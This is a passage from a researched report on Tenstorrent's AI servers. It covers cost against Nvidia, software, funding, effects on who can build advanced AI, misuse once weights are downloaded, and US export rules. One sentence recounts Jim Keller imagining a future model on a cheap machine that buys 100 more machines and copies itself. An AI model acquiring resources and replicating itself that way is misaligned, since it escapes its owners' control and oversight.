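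At higher speeds the comparison turns in Tenstorrent's favour. Going from 167 to 240 tokens per second makes the GB300's output almost five times as expensive, because the system has to serve far fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis gives no GB300 cost at 350 tokens per second, but Shan and colleagues tested special software that brought eight B200s to 340 on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. The system served one user at a time and handled about 160 tokens per second per GPU, including prompts. At the $2.31 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis assumes for a GB300, its output would cost about $36 per million tokens. A B200 probably costs less per hour, so Tenstorrent's $30 estimate for Nvidia looks reasonable at this speed.

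Several differences make the comparison rough. SemiAnalysis assumes the low costs of a very large cloud company, which would understate Nvidia's cost for an ordinary buyer. It also warns, in *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, that where different chips handle prefill and decode, its method divides the cost among only one of the two groups. Tenstorrent advertises its speeds for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, much longer than the prompts in the GB300 test, and long contexts slow GPUs down. In *SemiAnalysis' Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the Nvidia or AMD systems with results reached 200 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro in long coding sessions. The choice of model can also affect cost more than the choice of chip. With 8,000-token prompts, the B300 reached that speed at $1.41 per million tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 12 cents on the smaller Qwen3.5.

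A fivefold saving is plausible for buyers who need very fast output from a large model, but this estimate relies on Tenstorrent's own speed measurements and assumes the servers are kept busy. There is no evidence of a similar saving for slower output.

Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models and the services that run them, has tested video generation on Tenstorrent's hardware. Futurum Group reports that the hardware generated a five-second clip in 3.5 seconds, against a previous record of 20.9 seconds. That sixfold improvement is large, though Tenstorrent advertises a tenfold one and a time of 2.4 seconds. The test measured speed, so a buyer would need to know how many Galaxies produced the clip to work out the cost.

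There is less independent evidence for language models. In a July press release, Tenstorrent reported 900 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The fastest provider in Artificial Analysis's ranking for that model, Nebius, reached 263, and Tenstorrent was not among the top five. Its absence doesn't disprove the claim, because Cerebras is also missing from the top five, even though Artificial Analysis measured it at 981, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026).

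### Software

A cheap server saves little if engineers have to spend months getting each model to run on it. Tenstorrent claims that 90% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, "just work". To get that figure, it had AI agents pick thousands of models at random, convert them and check that the output was accurate. The test is good evidence that the chips can run a wide range of models, many more than the ten of 2023. But a model can pass the test and still run slowly, and a random sample of Hugging Face contains few models as large as DeepSeek.

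Making a model fast takes more work. Vartanians describes using an AI agent to speed up Swin-L, an image-recognition model, to ten images per second. The agent was allowed 60 coding attempts and kept 19 changes. It discarded others because they made the model slower or less accurate, ran out of memory or crashed. AI agents greatly reduce the extra work that Keller warned startups about, but Nvidia's customers can use the same agents.

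At the launch event, Mike Gorbinski of Virtu Financial, a trading firm, praised the speed of getting the new GLM-5.1 model working, which took weeks. Tenstorrent warned that the January core cut might require changes to programs written for a particular grid of cores. Customers can make such changes themselves because the software is open source.

### Orders and funding

Keller told Ward-Foxton in June that Tenstorrent was building 1,000 Galaxies and had sold at least half of them. At the launch price, all 1,000 would bring in $110 million, about as much as Nvidia's revenue every two hours. Ten customers had Galaxies on site, and some were ordering more. The biggest customer was ai&, a Japanese company whose chief executive, David Bennett, is a former Tenstorrent executive. By July, ai& had deployed more than 120 Galaxies.

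Keller's comparison of a $20 million Tenstorrent machine with a $100 million Nvidia order can also be roughly checked against list prices. At the launch price, $20 million buys about 180 Galaxies. Spending the full $100 million on B200s at $35,000 each would buy three times as much arithmetic capacity and nearly eight times as much memory bandwidth. The real gap would be smaller, because servers cost more than their GPUs, but the two purchases were almost certainly not equal in performance.

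The largest order Keller mentioned after the launch was for 96 Galaxies, which would cost $10.6 million at the April list price. That is hard to reconcile with the $20 million figure. He may have been including installation and support, or speaking loosely.

Tenstorrent licenses designs as well as selling chips and servers. An earlier set of its slides lists estimated revenue of more than $40 million for 2024 and about $200 million for 2025, along with about $150 million of orders for licensed designs over eight months. The 2025 figure therefore can't be read as hardware sales alone.

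Investors have been willing to pay for growth. Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent Announces a $1.5B Series E at a $6.2B valuation* names Trace Capital and Innovation X as the leaders of the October 2026 round. Virtu Financial, one of the customers that praised the product in May, also invested. The valuation includes the new money, so investors priced the existing business at $4.7 billion. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Qualcomm was reportedly in talks in June to buy Tenstorrent for $8 billion to $10 billion, though the price might have included payments that depended on later results.

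## What cheaper computing would change about who has advanced AI

When Prickett Morgan asked in 2023 why anyone needed another AI accelerator, Keller answered, "the world abhors monopoly". He argued that customers should be able to license a chip design, modify it and own the product they build from it, and said Nvidia wouldn't let them. Tenstorrent had met a similar obstacle when it tried to license a processor from the chip designer Arm. It found the price too high and Arm unwilling to change the design, so it built its own processor on RISC-V, an open standard. In Tenstorrent's *TechTechPotato*, Keller says he doesn't want "to have to ask somebody for permission" to add a data type.

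Keller also thinks open source speeds up progress. He told Prickett Morgan that twenty companies would each have 50 people spend two years building the same thing, a total of 2,000 person-years for one result. He thought a shared project would have moved much faster. He told Anadolu Agency (2025) in October that developing an AI processor doesn't take $100 billion, whatever people would like you to believe. Tenstorrent has an interest in this view, since it licenses designs and gains when outsiders improve its software.

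Ward-Foxton reports that by June 2026, Keller saw two groups that wanted control of their own hardware and software: governments building national AI infrastructure, and the largest AI laboratories. Selling to governments would spread advanced AI more widely, but selling to the laboratories would strengthen companies that already lead.

### Keller on the risks of wide access

In a November 2022 conversation with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the artist Jonathan Pageau, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI*, Keller said he worried "a lot more about people burning down the world" than about AI. He expected costs to fall so fast that everyone would soon have their own AI, much as personal computers had ended the corporate monopoly on computing, whereas some people feared a winner-take-all outcome.

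When Pageau objected that developing AI takes immense amounts of money, Keller called that "a transient thing" and said it would cost nothing in 30 years. He also described a friend who had trained a language model on a fairly small computer. Keller said, though not as a warning, that in ten years the friend could afford a machine as smart as a human, and that the model on it could buy 100 more machines and copy itself.

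Pageau thought people would inevitably turn AI into a weapon. Keller replied that deterrence had worked for nuclear weapons, and that weapons could become far more dangerous without very intelligent AI. He accepted that society sometimes has to regulate technology, though his example was advertising on internet platforms. He doesn't appear to have said whether cheaper accelerators would make AI easier to misuse.

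### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper computing helps both newcomers and leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars and gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ is the price performance of the hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Keller's chips would improve *f*ₕ but not *f*ₐ.

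When computing gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). If the price of computing fell to a fifth, a project that needed $100 million of computing would need $20 million, which many more companies and governments can afford. A laboratory that kept spending $100 million would get five times the computing.

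Suppose a model gains one point of performance for every tenfold increase in computing. A laboratory that spends $1 billion is two points ahead of a company that spends $10 million. A fivefold price cut raises both by 0.7 points. The company can now do things that only richer developers could do before, but it is still two points behind.

Keller's career includes a good example of the performance effect. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jim Keller* (2024), he recalls that Apple avoided other chip companies' margins by designing its own phone processors and buying wafers directly from the manufacturer. It spent the savings on larger chips, which had twice as many transistors as some competitors' chips for the same cost.

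The fivefold example assumes that hardware is the only cost. If hardware is 60% of a $100 million project, cutting its price to a fifth reduces the total to $52 million. A laboratory whose other costs grow in proportion to its hardware would get only about twice as much computing from the same budget.

Several things could narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Pilz and colleagues note that Google, Meta and Amazon develop their own chips and probably pay less for computing than outsiders do, so a cut in Nvidia's margin would help smaller developers more than it would help Google. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gains almost nothing there. In trading, however, a slight advantage over a rival can be worth a lot, and cheap chips wouldn't remove that advantage if every trader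 could buy them.

A fivefold cut in cost would also be a one-time gain on top of an existing trend. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI accelerators doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which gives a fivefold improvement in 4.6 years. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. At those rates combined, a $100 million project would become a $20 million one in about 15 months without Keller's cut. The rates may differ for language models, but meeting his lower target seems more likely to give developers a head start of a year or two than to permanently change who can train advanced AI.

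Server prices rose in 2026, at Tenstorrent as well as Nvidia, but the cost of generating tokens still fell.

### Cheap inference needs models people can download

Tenstorrent's best evidence concerns inference, and cheap inference spreads AI differently from cheap training. The owner of a Galaxy server can run DeepSeek R1 because DeepSeek published the weights, but can't run a model whose developer keeps the weights private, however little the server cost. Customers use such a model over the internet, and the developer decides who has access and at what price. If the developer's computing becomes cheaper, it can lower that price or keep the savings.

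How far cheap inference spreads advanced AI therefore depends on how good the downloadable models are, which depends on companies that can afford to train large models and choose to give them away. Everyone else avoids the cost of training but still needs a lot of hardware to run a large model quickly. The 16 servers in Tenstorrent's DeepSeek demonstration cost $2.56 million at the November price. A hospital group or a ministry might pay that, but most individuals couldn't.

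### What else limits access

Electricity doesn't become cheaper when chips do. If chips fell to a fifth of their price but each used as much power as before, a laboratory spending the same amount on them would need five times the electricity. $100 million buys 625 Galaxy servers at $160,000 each, and they draw 5 to 6 megawatts before cooling. At a fifth of the price, it would buy 3,125 servers drawing 25 to 31 megawatts, and the buyer would need a site with that much power.

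Chip supply is another limit. If factories can't make more accelerators, a lower price only lengthens the queue, and no buyer gets five times as many. Tenstorrent's chips can add to the total supply because they don't compete for HBM. Availability may have mattered as much as price to buyers facing a year's wait for Nvidia's machines. But the 1,000 Galaxies Tenstorrent was building in June contain only 32,000 chips.

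A shortage of skilled staff or data limits training more than it limits inference. Pilz and colleagues note that splitting a training run across a very large cluster is a difficult engineering problem, and that leading developers increasingly keep their algorithmic improvements secret. They also cite a forecast that developers could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. A newcomer with $20 million of computing would still need skilled staff to use it.

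### Independence and misuse

The strongest demand for ownership comes from governments and companies that sell to them. In June 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that renting AI instead of owning it was "a national security risk". Cohere sells models that customers run on their own machines, so Gomez has a commercial reason to argue this. Keith Witek, Tenstorrent's chief operating officer, made a similar case in Cyprus in May. According to Kiprinform's *Tenstorrent COO Keith Witek discusses AI sovereignty at Doers Summit in Limassol* (2026), Witek described sovereignty as a practical question of which technology a country can control, operate and secure.

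Owning the machines gives a country some protection. A foreign company can't switch them off by closing an account, and hospitals or courts can use AI without sending records abroad. But the country still has to buy replacement chips from a company whose exports the US government controls. Cheap accelerators would also put pressure on Nvidia to lower its prices, which would help even buyers who stay with Nvidia.

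Criminals can benefit from the same privacy as hospitals. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible. They expect dangerous abilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the models of the largest investors and then to reach others as costs fall. This delay gives defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, a leading developer could use its better model to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do. In biology, however, even a better model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped create.

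Faster price cuts shorten that interval for anyone who has to train a model. Chip prices matter less for a model that people can already download. Someone who needs ten million tokens for a harmful project would pay $60 at $6 per million, and a fivefold price cut would save them $48. Cheap inference matters much more to an attacker or defender who wants thousands of copies working around the clock. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would therefore spread its abilities more than any saving Tenstorrent offers.

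### Policies that count chips

Governments can see large purchases of hardware more easily than what a developer is teaching a model, because advanced accelerators are physical goods from a few suppliers. As long as a leading model needs a very expensive cluster, governments need to watch only a few buyers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

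US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require exporters of the most advanced chips to state the shipment's total processing performance in their licence applications and attach a purchase order. The government generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered.

As computing got cheaper, a limit set in dollars would allow more computation, and more people could afford to exceed a limit set in operations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025, would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that officials considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. About 345 Galaxies running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. They would cost $55 million today and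 $11 million after a fivefold price cut.

Keller's other ideas would also make counting harder, because officials would have more sellers to follow if many companies licensed designs and built their own accelerators. The rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, showed another weakness in the controls. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips made to comply with the 2022 US controls, before a later rule banned those chips too. The case is better evidence that the controls came late, and that a skilled developer can do a lot with weaker chips, than that the controls don't work, as some observers concluded.

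### How US export rules treat chips like Blackhole

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates chip exports. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Blackhole card rated at 664 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic has a TPP of about 5,300, compared with 36,000 for Nvidia's B200.

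BIS simplified its main category for these chips, 3A090, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stricter of the category's two parts covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Blackhole appears to fall under it, in which case exporting the chip to China requires a licence, but Tenstorrent doesn't appear to have published an official classification. A chip 10% slower than Blackhole would be just under the threshold.

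In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences to export a chip to China case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). Blackhole is far below both limits, with a bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second. But limits on individual chips work better for Nvidia's designs than for Keller's, which get their speed by linking many modest chips. The 32 chips in a Galaxy have a combined bandwidth of 16,000 gigabytes per second.

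The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 counts the combined computing power of chips. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

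If BIS classifies Blackhole as its speed suggests, about 65 Galaxies, with a total list price of $10.4 million, would reach the threshold. About 333 B200s would also reach it, at $11.7 million for the GPUs alone, so Tenstorrent's hardware is not yet a much cheaper way to reach it. Keller said that an order of 96 Galaxies was going outside the US. That order comes to nearly 18 million TPP, and its owner could rent about two thirds of it to Chinese companies before Tenstorrent needed a licence under this part of the rule.

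The same rule affects Keller's plan to license designs. It requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the strictest category unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list, and it leaves the factories fewer ways to show otherwise. A small company that adapts a Tenstorrent design could face more paperwork than Nvidia.

Keller objects to the controls on other grounds. DigiTimes headlined a July 2025 interview with him *US restrictions only accelerate China's chip development*. Tenstorrent has business in China, where it launched its general-purpose processor with local partners, according to Liang and Chen's *Tenstorrent advances RISC-V AI chips in China with former Arm China CEO*. US officials share part of his concern. According to Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), BIS wants to deter companies from replacing American-designed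 chips with Chinese ones. A cheap American accelerator could help in countries where Tenstorrent is allowed to sell it, but it would also give buyers there more of the computing that Washington is trying to track.
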